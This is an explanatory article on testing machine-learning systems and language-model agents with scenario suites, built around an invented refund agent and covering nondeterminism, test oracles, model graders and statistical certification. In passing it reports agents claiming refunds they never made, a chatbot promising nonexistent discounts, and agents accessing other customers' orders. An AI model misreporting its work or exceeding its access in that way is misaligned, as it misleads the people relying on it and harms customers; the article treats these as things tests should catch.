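# Testing machine-learning systems with suites of scenarios and contexts

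## How testing a learned system differs from testing rule-based software

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For conventional software, testers can usually find out what the program should do by consulting the rules the programmer wrote it to follow. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model, a mathematical function often with billions of numerical settings, until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Image classifiers, the perception software of automated cars and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way. One way to check before release whether such a system does its job is to build a suite of scenarios (described situations, each with a starting state, a task and a stated acceptable outcome) and run the system through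 them in varied contexts, such as different languages, users or weather.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions over several steps. This one receives a customer's message, looks up the order with a software tool, and pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and any refund above €200 needs an employee's approval. The system under test consists of the model and the code, tools and prompts (written instructions) around it.

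### What a unit test takes for granted

Suppose the shop had no agent, only a web form and a function that takes the number of days since delivery and returns "refund" or "decline". A programmer would check the function with a unit test, a short program that calls one piece of code with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected output. Here the input is 31 and the expected output is "decline". The test needs to run only once, because the same code will return the same result tomorrow. If it fails, the programmer finds the wrong line and corrects it. With a second test at 30 days, the programmer has run every line and checked both sides of the function's only boundary.

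Two tests can cover every possible number of days only if the result of a test does not depend on which value the tester picks from a range. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Their example is a car's braking system, whose speeds they divide into four ranges. Under the hypothesis, a test at 35 km/h also covers 72 km/h, because both speeds are in the range from 30 to 80. With rule-based software, a programmer can read the code to check whether it treats the whole range alike.

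When the agent does the job instead, a customer might write that her jacket came "about a month ago", that the zip has broken, and that she has been in hospital since. No document gives the exact wording of the right reply, and the returns policy doesn't mention hospital stays. The agent could reasonably look up the delivery date and decline politely, or hand the case to an employee, and it could phrase either reply in thousands of ways.

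Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, trace the difference to the specification. The engineering standard they quote requires a specification to be complete, precise and verifiable. A learned component cannot have such a specification, because its training data fix the expected behaviour for only a sample of the possible inputs. Its requirements are therefore stated as probabilities, which a unit test cannot express. In their example, a system that recognises traffic signs on German roads has to detect stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%.

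Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, loses most of its meaning too. A neural network performs much the same calculations whatever the input, so a single photograph executes practically all of its code. That test shows the tester almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph, because the behaviour depends on the network's numerical settings. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which requires the tests to drive the network's units above a chosen level of activity. But Jöckel and colleagues doubt that coverage criteria transfer well to systems that work in open surroundings, where small changes in input can also produce large changes in output. This sensitivity weakens the uniformity hypothesis, since a system that passes a test on one sign in light rain may fail on the same sign in slightly heavier rain. Wiesbrock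 and Großmann want to keep a version of the hypothesis by dividing the operational domain (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work) into finer categories and attaching probabilities to them. Testers would then have to find out by experiment how fine the categories need to be.

Fixing a failure also works differently. A failed unit test leads developers to a faulty line of code, but a trained model has no equivalent of that line. Its builders can only train a new model. Jöckel and colleagues add that the builders then need a new test set, because knowledge of the old one could leak into the new model. The refund agent's team can reword the prompt instead, which takes less work, but this can change the agent's behaviour in scenarios it used to pass, so the team has to run those again.

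### Three things that "probabilistic" can mean

People often explain these differences by calling learned systems probabilistic. The word covers three separate facts, each with different consequences for a tester. First, the output can be random, so the same input can give different results. Second, nobody knows which inputs the system will receive, such as which messages customers will send or which signs a car will meet in which weather. Third, even a fixed function is right on some inputs and wrong on others, and because no known rule separates them, its builders can state only the proportion it gets wrong.

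A little notation keeps them apart. Let x be one scenario in one context, w(x) its exposure (the share of real use that it makes up), and p(x) the probability that a run on x is acceptable. The chance that a case drawn at random from real use goes well is then

R = Σ w(x) · p(x), summed over all x.

Randomness in the output means that p(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Uncertainty about the inputs concerns w(x). An image classifier that always returns the same label for the same image has no randomness in its output, so every p(x) is either 0 or 1. It can still have R = 0.91 if the images it gets right make up 91% of those it receives. Running it again on the same photograph yields no new information, so the tester needs more photographs. For the refund agent, p(x) might be 0.8 on the hospital message. One acceptable reply is then weak evidence, and the tester needs repeated runs as well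 as more scenarios.

Users of the web form and of a learned system are both unpredictable, but a programmer can work out the form's p(x) for any x by reading the code, including inputs that nobody has tried. For a learned system, the tester must estimate R from a sample, so any defect in the sample affects the estimate. According to Wiesbrock and Großmann, the sample must cover the whole domain, reflect how often things occur there, and be large enough for a valid statistical statement. Jöckel and colleagues give snow-covered traffic signs as an example of what testers leave out when nobody writes down the factors that matter. A test set photographed in summer has w(x) = 0 for all such signs, so the 91% it yields applies only to summer conditions.

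### Why a language model can vary at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature T is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

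A high temperature (T) flattens the probabilities, and a low T concentrates them on the top-scoring tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score. It no longer samples at random, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of a large, freely downloadable model from the Qwen family. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,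 New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The usual explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and according to this explanation, the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab agrees about rounding but rejects the claim about finishing order, because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a processor gives results that are identical to the last bit.

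The output varies because the server processes requests in batches of varying size. The arithmetic routines split their sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the rounding. The last decimals of the scores computed for one customer's request therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When two tokens score almost the same, these small differences can change which one is chosen, and a different token changes the input to everything that follows. When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order of addition the same at any batch size, all 1,000 runs produced identical text. However, a trial job on a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after they improved one component.

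*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) emphasizes numerical precision, since 16-bit numbers round more coarsely than 32-bit ones. This is compatible with the batch explanation, because the batch can change the order of addition while the precision determines how much that change matters. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the small differences also shift the token probabilities, and so can affect what the model produces at temperatures above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two things a tester needs for exact replay at those temperatures, a fixed seed to make the random draws repeatable and deterministic, batch-independent arithmetic to remove the remaining variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact reproducibility as a tractable engineering problem and describes a project with lower overhead,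 LLM-42, which verifies outputs and rolls them back. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs determinism.

Exact replay is useful, especially for finding out why a run went wrong, but it does little for the pass rate. Like the image classifier, a fully deterministic agent has every p(x) at 0 or 1 and still makes errors. A customer who writes "approximately a month ago" has supplied a different x, which may produce a different result. If the shop runs its agent at a temperature above zero and the tester sets it to zero to get consistent results, the tester has measured a different system from the one customers use.

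### The oracle problem and flaky tests

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from possibly incorrect behaviour. In the unit test, the oracle was an equals sign. An equals sign would be useless for the Feynman texts. If the most common text were stored as the expected output, 922 of the 1,000 runs would fail, even though "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct.

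For classifiers, the usual oracle is a label that a person has given each example. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, points out that the data then serve as the oracle and can be wrong or ambiguous. If a photograph shows a bucket of oranges and the label can name only one object, either "bucket" or "oranges" would be correct, but a classifier that picks the one not in the label is marked wrong. Some labels, such as whether a cancer therapy worked, take long observation to establish. Better labelling helps only up to a point. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, observe that people fit models precisely when they have no analytical specification, because if they had one, they would have written an algorithm instead.

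Agents make the problem worse. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness for an agent as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request has many acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. A check must accept any of these responses and still catch real failures. Testers often use a second language model, called a model grader, to judge the responses, but it also makes mistakes.

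Huo and colleagues also argue that many failures don't show in the agent's final reply and are visible only in its trajectory, the record of its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results. The refund agent might open a stranger's order before paying the right amount to the right person, and a check on the payment alone would miss this. Or the agent might misread a date at step 7, with no visible error until step 50. Commercial tools already record trajectories, but the researchers find that developers seldom turn what they see there into automatic checks. Their article surveys problems and offers a checklist, but it does not measure how much an agent improves when its developers follow the advice.

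Huo and colleagues also liken tests of agents to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. In conventional software, flakiness is a defect to remove, and it often comes from parts of a program running at the same time or from tests that interfere with one another. With an agent, mixed results may accurately reflect how it behaves. In that case, rerunning a failed test until it passes hides how often the agent fails. An agent that fails one run in five will pass at least once in three attempts 99.2% of the time.

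Tests can be much flakier in theory than in practice, as Jarma and colleagues found when they studied probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code whose results come from random sampling. They took 17 properties that a sound model should have from a widely used textbook and wrote an automatic oracle for each. One oracle, for example, accepts a distribution as symmetric if its mean and median differ by no more than a tenth of its standard deviation. They call a test theoretically flaky if every run has some chance of passing and some chance of failing, and practically flaky if repeated runs actually show both outcomes. Fourteen of the 17 properties can give rise to theoretically flaky tests. The team ran 123 tests, each pairing one property with one model, 200 times each. Six tests were practically flaky, and these involved only five models, all of them complex.

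The result is encouraging, with two cautions. First, a test whose verdict changes once in a thousand runs would show no change in 200 runs about four times in five, so a clean record does not rule out rare failures. Second, each of these statistical tests computes its verdict from thousands of random draws, so the verdict rarely changes between runs unless the measured quantity is close to the limit. One conversation with the refund agent is a single draw. A closer counterpart would be a check on the share of acceptable replies over many conversations, and Huo and colleagues ask for test frameworks that support such checks.

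### A high average can hide a failing scenario

Data scientists were evaluating models long before software testers took an interest. They hold back part of the data from training, run the finished model on it, and report accuracy, the number of correct outputs divided by the number of cases. Jöckel and colleagues note that this leaves out much of what a software tester would expect. The evaluation ends when the data run out, whether or not they covered what matters, and the report commonly gives only the overall accuracy, without indicating which cases failed.

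In a test of a named behaviour, by contrast, someone states one thing the system must do and collects cases of exactly that. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund gift card payments onto a gift card, since otherwise a thief could turn stolen cards into cash. The shop compares two versions of its agent on 1,000 held-out conversations, 20 of which involve a gift card (the figures are invented).

| Conversations | Earlier version | New version |
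|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 960 acceptable (96.0%) | 970 acceptable (97.0%) |
| 20 with a gift card | 19 acceptable (95%) | 2 acceptable (10%) |
| The other 980 | 941 acceptable (96.0%) | 968 acceptable (98.8%) |

The new version has a better average even though it has almost stopped following the gift-card policy, because the 27 conversations it gained elsewhere outweigh the 17 it lost there. Seca warns that a model with a better aggregate can do worse on particular kinds of input, and recommends a hand-picked set of inputs on which any new model must always produce the expected output. For an agent whose output varies, "always" has to be replaced with a required pass rate. Another reason to distrust the average here is that it weights gift cards by their current exposure of 2%, which may rise once thieves hear about the new version.

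Named tests find only the failures someone thought to test for. A representative sample picks up unforeseen failures roughly in proportion to how often they occur, provided someone reads the failed cases instead of only checking the percentage that failed.

### The parts that remain ordinary software

Much of a learned system is ordinary code. In the refund agent, this code is a harness that feeds the model its input and acts on its output. A parser turns the model's text into a call to the refund tool, a permission check compares the amount with the limit, and the tool moves the money. Jöckel and colleagues make the same division between model and code for classifiers, where conventional testing methods still suit the code that prepares the data and handles the results.

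These parts need ordinary unit tests, which don't require the model. The tester writes the model's output by hand and passes it to the harness: a refund of €200.01 with no approval, a negative amount, an order number that belongs to another customer, the same refund requested twice, a call with a missing bracket. Each input has one correct outcome, so one run is enough to check it. Any failure, even a 1% failure rate on the permission check, is a bug that somebody can trace to a line of code and fix.

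The division between learned behaviour and code gives the shop a reason to move requirements from the prompt into code where it can. If the prompt tells the agent never to refund more than €200 without approval, the agent may not always comply, so the tester must estimate how often it does. A correct check in the harness enforces the limit whatever the model produces. The agent's reply to a customer whose refund the harness has blocked is still learned behaviour, so it needs a scenario.

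Neither kind of test can replace the other. Jarma and colleagues also tried mutation testing, in which a tool plants small errors in a program to see whether the tests catch them. The tool produced 3,797 altered versions of their statistical models, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or changing a constant. Most of these versions crashed before the tests could check any statistical property. The errors that the tests missed had no significant effect on the distributions the models produced, and the checks of most properties rarely or never caught a planted error. The team concluded that mutation testing for such models should plant both ordinary coding errors and errors that distort a distribution.

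## Stating what must hold and how each output is judged

The rule behind the permission check, that no refund above €200 goes out without approval, is already precise enough to test. Requirements for learned behaviour usually start much vaguer. If the shop's managers ask for an agent that "handles refunds correctly", two testers could read the same 100 conversations and disagree about how many meet that requirement. One might want the agent to politely refuse the customer who was in hospital, while the other expects it to pass her to an employee.

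### From a vague request to a testable requirement

To make the request testable, the tester writes down five things. The starting state is the state of the shop's test database before the run, which records that a customer bought an €80 jacket with a gift card and received it 12 days ago. The event is her message that the jacket doesn't fit and she wants her money back. The acceptable outcome is one €80 refund onto a gift card, with every other order unchanged. The oracle is a program that checks the database for this outcome after the run, and the threshold is the share of runs that must produce it.

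The acceptable outcome takes the most work to define because writing it down reveals decisions that still need to be made. For the hospital message, someone with authority over the returns policy has to decide whether to accept a refusal, a handover or both. Otherwise, the oracle will judge each run without a fixed rule, and its verdicts may be inconsistent.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, gives such requirements a general form:

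P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ

Here f is the agent, x is the input, f(x) is the output of one run, and φ is the condition that the output must meet. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and θ is the threshold. The probability P is the long-run share of acceptable runs, written p(x) earlier. The tester can only estimate it, and nine acceptable runs out of ten do not establish that it is 0.9. The unit test's f(x) = y is the special case in which only one output is acceptable and the threshold is 1.

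For agents, x has to include the starting state, and f(x) has to include more than the reply. Bhardwaj defines the evaluator, his term for the oracle, as a function of the input and the final output. That definition is too narrow for the refund agent, whose most important output is a change in a database.

The shop sets two requirements:

| | Right decision | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The agent pays, declines or hands over the case as the policy prescribes | No money goes to an account or card that did not pay for the customer's order |
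| Counted over | Each scenario separately | All runs together |
| Threshold | At least 85% of runs meet the condition | Fewer than 1 run in 1,000 breaks it |

The shop applies the 85% threshold to each scenario so that good results on ordinary returns cannot make up for poor results on gift cards. Refunds to the wrong account are too rare to estimate separately for each scenario, so the shop counts them over all runs. The resulting rate depends on which scenarios the suite contains.

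### Requirements without a number

Many important requirements do not specify a measurement. United Nations Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) sort the regulation's requirements into specific, general and soft ones, and describe the evidence a manufacturer needs for each.

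A specific requirement often has a metric and a reference value. For example, the regulation specifies how closely the car may follow the vehicle ahead, so every test of that clause ends in a pass or a fail. The manufacturer submits a matrix of all the test cases with their results, and must also explain how it compiled the matrix and how well the cases cover the operational domain.

A general requirement is just as binding but harder to test. The car must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, so the manufacturer must first work out which collisions those are. Op den Camp and de Gelder would use statistics on how often situations arise to decide what is foreseeable. To decide what is preventable, they would ask what a safe and competent human driver could have avoided, though researchers are still working out how to quantify that. The manufacturer then uses an argument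 supported by figures as evidence that the car meets the requirement.

Soft requirements use words such as "aim to". For example, the car shall aim to stay stable in its lane so that it doesn't confuse other road users, but the regulation gives no metric for confusion. The manufacturer shows how the car behaves in the relevant scenarios, and the authorities read the test reports and make spot checks.

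The refund agent has requirements of all three kinds. Making the right refund decision is a specific requirement. "The agent must not cause customers avoidable losses" is general, and the limit on wrong accounts covers only part of it. "The agent should sound sympathetic" is soft.

Testers can sometimes turn a soft requirement into a specific one. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method for defining competent driving with formulas, such as one for the distance between two cars. Expert assessors' opinions of a person's driving help establish the acceptable range of values. So far the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway, and extending it to other scenarios and to the driving cultures of Europe would take far more work. The shop could ask employees to rate replies for tone and look for features that the good ones share. But an unsympathetic message can easily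 satisfy a rule such as "the reply contains an apology", so spot checks may serve the shop better than a poor measure.

### Severity sets the threshold

The two thresholds are far apart because one failure does much more damage than the other. Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop €6 on average, mostly for the employee who deals with the complaint. A refund to a stranger costs €300, because the shop must pay again and investigate, and may lose a customer. An agent that just meets both requirements then costs the shop 0.15 × €6 = €0.90 per conversation in wrong decisions and 0.001 × €300 = €0.30 in refunds to strangers. If the shop also tolerated refunds to strangers in 15% of runs, they would cost it €45 per conversation.

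Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate the risk of an automated car in the same way. For each scenario they multiply the exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, and they add up the results over the operational domain. In the notation used earlier, with s(x) for the severity of a failure,

risk = Σ w(x) · (1 − p(x)) · s(x), summed over all x.

A threshold can also be based on the performance of whatever the system replaces. Under the principle of positive risk balance, an automated car must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. A related French principle requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. To apply this idea, the shop would measure its own employees on the same scenarios. If they decide correctly 95% of the time, a threshold of 85% would allow a drop in quality, and the managers should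 know that before they approve it.

The shop has to write down both numbers before the first run. A tester who has already seen a result of 83% can easily find reasons to accept 80% as enough, or to dismiss the worst-scoring scenario as unrealistic. If a threshold turns out to be unreasonable, the shop can change it, record why, and test again with fresh runs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the same discipline for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, providers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose (paragraph 8). Testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently (paragraph 6), and the remaining risk must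 be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall (paragraph 5).

The article contains no figures, so each provider must choose thresholds it can defend. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of areas the annex covers. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

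The rules for Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A shop's refund agent is not in any of the areas that the National Law Review lists, so for it the Act is more a model of good practice than an obligation.

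### Oracles that a program can apply

Once the shop has its requirements, it needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether each run met them. It makes sense to start with the oracle that is easiest to repeat and least likely to misjudge a run, and then add others to catch what it misses.

In a **check of the resulting state**, a program compares the test database after the run with the one the scenario requires. The wording of the agent's reply does not affect the result, and each check takes almost no work once someone has built a test copy of the shop's systems. The program should compare the whole database, because checking only the customer's order would miss a second refund on someone else's.

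A state check also exposes an agent that announces a refund it never made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and measures it on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. False successes made up 3% of failed runs in the telecom tasks and 45% to 48% in the domains where only the agent can operate the tools. Reading the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the state. The study tried five model graders with five kinds of prompt, and also a stronger set-up with the full task specifications. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Simple classifiers trained on word statistics reached 0.83.

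State checks miss actions that don't change the state, such as opening a stranger's order on the way to making a correct payment. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scored agents on retail and airline tasks twice, first on outcome alone and then on whether they had also followed the procedure. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and a Mistral model's fell from 0.68 to 0.16. State checks also miss promises, which don't change the database. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, mention a Canadian airline that became liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist.

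**Rules that every output must obey.** Some conditions must hold in every scenario. A refund must never exceed the price paid, a reply must never contain another customer's address, and every tool call must have the required fields. The tester writes each rule once and needs no expected answer for individual scenarios, so the shop can apply the same rules to real conversations after release. A metamorphic relation is a similar rule for pairs of runs, and it defines how a known change to the input should affect the output. A useless agent can still obey such rules, since one that declines every request never refunds too much or reveals an address.

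**Checks of the sequence of actions** examine the agent's trajectory. In the framework that Kohl and colleagues built at BMW and Amazon Web Services, assertions (lines of test code that stop the test when a condition is false) compare the recorded steps with what the tester expects. An assertion could require the refund agent to look up the order before it calls the refund tool and to open no other customer's order.

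A check that requires one exact sequence will fail good runs, because an agent may reasonably look up either the delivery date or the payment method first. The tester should therefore specify only the order that matters. *Beyond Task Completion* uses a looser check, which subtracts the actions a scenario requires from those the agent performed. Any actions left over are unnecessary or unauthorised. Neither method can detect that the agent invented a returns policy in its reply, because both check only the agent's actions and not the content of its messages.

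Kohl and colleagues also replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared text. Like the handwritten outputs in the harness tests, a mock helps find faults in the code but can't measure the agent's pass rate.

**Comparison with a reference.** Someone writes the right answer in advance and a program compares the output with it. This works well for an amount, a date or the label of an image, if the label is right. For free text, the program can compute a similarity score, but the tester must choose a cut-off. "We have refunded your €80" and "We have not refunded your €80" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two correct refusals may share almost no words.

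### Human judgement and model graders

People can judge what the programs miss, such as whether a refusal was polite or an explanation of the policy was accurate. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, so two employees should independently judge some of the same conversations. If they differ on one case in ten, the acceptable outcome probably needs a clearer definition, and a finer threshold is of little use until it has one.

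Model graders are meant to approximate human judgement at a price that allows thousands of runs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, people checked a random sample of 150 of the grader's assessments and confirmed 89.3%. An error rate of about one in nine is large for a team that wants to know whether its agent scores above or below 85%. The grader may also give different verdicts on the same output. Bhardwaj handles this by treating the agent and the grader as one random process, but this gives the pass rate of the pair, which may differ from the agent's own.

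Some errors arise because the software cannot read a verdict from the grader's output. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) asked eight small graders to write their scores as text, and its software substituted 0.5 whenever it could not find a score. The researchers later found that this had happened in 20.6% of cases for one grader, 14.1% for another, and none for five others. The substitution hardly affected the study's conclusions, but it could decide the result of a test against a threshold. Testers should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately and have a person judge those runs.

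The grader can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses cases with human labels to decide how certain a grader must be before its verdict counts. An uncertain grader first searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, a person judges the case. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the grader gives. The shop still needs human verdicts on the remaining cases, because a pass rate without them would cover only the conversations that were easy to judge.

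### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the tester knows how often a grader errs, simple algebra can correct the pass rate. Let a be the share of good answers that the grader passes, b the share of bad answers that it passes, and p the agent's true pass rate. The share of all answers that the grader passes is

q = a·p + b·(1 − p), so p = (q − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a grader passes 99% of good runs and 40% of bad ones, and it passes 92% of the agent's runs overall. The true pass rate is (0.92 − 0.40) / (0.99 − 0.40) ≈ 0.88. Out of 1,000 runs, about 881 were good, and the grader passed 872 of them. It also passed 48 of the 119 bad ones, for a total of 920. The grader was right on 94% of runs even though it passed 40% of the bad ones.

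The same grader cannot test the requirement on wrong accounts. It wrongly fails 1% of good answers, so it would produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 runs, while the shop allows only one real failure. Testing for rare and severe failures requires an oracle with almost no false alarms, and the state check meets that requirement for wrong accounts.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b, which come from a sample people have judged. Suppose employees judge 200 conversations and find 24 bad ones. If the grader passed about 40% of those 24, the true value of b could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The corrected pass rate would then range from 91% down to 82%, so it could be above or below the threshold.

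Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test that can certify a system. The test assumes that the failure rate is too high unless the data show otherwise, and it limits the chance of certifying a system that is too unreliable. It works with failures: α is the highest tolerable failure rate, t the share of bad answers that the grader fails, and u the share of good answers that it fails. For the shop's grader, α = 0.15, t = 0.60 and u = 0.01. An agent exactly at the limit would have the grader failing a share

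α′ = u + (t − u)·α = 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.15 ≈ 0.099

of its runs. To certify the agent with at most a 5% risk of error, the share that the grader fails must be lower still, below

α′ − 1.645 · √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·u(1 − u)/m₀ ].

N is the number of runs that only the grader has judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human sample. The first term under the root accounts for chance in the graded runs, and the other two account for the uncertainty about t and u. With N = 2,000, m₁ = 24 and m₀ = 176, the limit is 7.0%. The grader failed 8% of the runs, which is above the limit, so the shop cannot certify its agent. If the shop knew t and u exactly, the limit would be 8.8% and the agent would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and they found it in every practical method they tried.

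Grading more runs would hardly help, because nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 24 bad answers. Even with 20,000 graded runs, the limit rises only to 7.1%. The shop would do better to have people judge more bad answers or to find a better grader.

It might even do better without this grader. Feng and colleagues prove that adding a grader improves on human labels alone only if the grader is good enough, and this one is not. By the same kind of approximation, an agent could be certified on the 200 human verdicts alone if its observed failure rate were below 10.8%. With the grader, its corrected rate must be below 10.1%, a stricter limit. If the grader caught 90% of bad answers instead of 60%, the limit would rise to 12.5%, and the agent could be certified with its failure rate of 12%.

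*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range when human labels are scarce. If the shop had good reason to believe that b lies between 30% and 50%, the corrected pass rate would lie between about 86% and 90%. The study found that such limits make estimates more stable, especially when labels are few, but introduce a small bias. The shop would need evidence for its range, because here the range alone is enough to put the agent above the threshold.

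### When the agent changes and the grader stays the same

All these corrections assume that the grader's error rates are the same in the test as in the sample that people judged. A new version of the agent can change those rates even if the grader stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. On the same tasks, all three graders accepted a failed repair more often when it came from a stronger agent, presumably because a stronger agent's mistakes look more like correct work.

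Suppose the shop's new agent has a true pass rate of 80% but writes more convincing replies, so the grader now passes 60% of bad answers instead of 40%. The grader then passes 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 91.2% of the runs. The old correction turns this into 86.8%, so an agent that should fail appears to meet the threshold.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is more optimistic about comparing a model before and after a change. He argues that a grader's biases cancel out as long as they are the same both times and the change doesn't fall entirely within the grader's blind spots. The formula partly supports him. If a and b stay constant, the difference between the two reported rates is (a − b) times the true difference, so the comparison shows the right direction of change but understates its size. With the shop's grader, a true drop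 of 10 points would appear as a drop of 5.9. However, the SWE-bench result gives a reason to doubt that a and b stay constant when an agent improves, and even if they do, a comparison cannot show whether the agent reaches 85%.

The safest course is to have people judge a fresh random sample from each new version. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting the rate only where the human-judged sample covers the new agent's behaviour, and reporting a range of possible values elsewhere. Its protocol has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live graders, which the paper lists as its next step.

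### Expected results copied from present behaviour

Writing acceptable outcomes by hand is tedious. Recording the system's current behavior as the expected result is much faster, but it turns any existing error into a requirement. If the agent wrongly refunds gift-card purchases to a bank account, the recorded test passes. When the team corrects the agent, the test fails, and someone has to work out whether the agent or the test is wrong.

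Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes tests for ordinary software. They took 145 past changes to three open-source projects, planted small faults in the changed code, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

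Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one example from SciPy, a scientific computing library, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call produced an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, which discards every test that reveals a fault there. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 11% to 29% of the tests that would have survived this rule enforced the planted fault. They followed these tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. The faults were artificial and only one model wrote the tests, so the percentages may differ elsewhere, but the rule would have the same effect with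 any model.

To avoid this, the shop should have someone use the returns policy to write the expected results before seeing the agent's answers. Recorded conversations are still useful for noticing changes if the shop labels them as records of past behaviour and has a person decide whether each change is an error.

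## Choosing the scenarios and contexts

A tester who writes expected results from the returns policy still has to decide which cases to write them for. The shop's customers use several languages, their orders are in many different states, and the order database is slow on some days. No suite can include every combination of these conditions, so the tester follows six steps: define the operational domain, list the factors that could affect the agent's behaviour, give each factor a few values, exclude impossible combinations, choose a set from the rest, and record what the set leaves out.

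### From an operational domain to a list of factors

Automated driving has the most detailed definitions of an operational domain. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard ISO 34501, under which a domain can restrict place, weather and time of day, and can require particular traffic or road features to be present or absent. The researchers write the domain as a file that software can check. In their example, lanes must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the user must specify which side of the road traffic uses, because that field has no default.

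A restrictive definition includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything it does not exclude. The choice affects how much the tester has to do. If the shop lists English, German, Spanish and Polish, a message in Turkish lies outside the domain, and the tester only has to check that the agent passes it to an employee. If the shop excludes only Chinese, the agent must also handle Turkish, and the tester needs scenarios for it.

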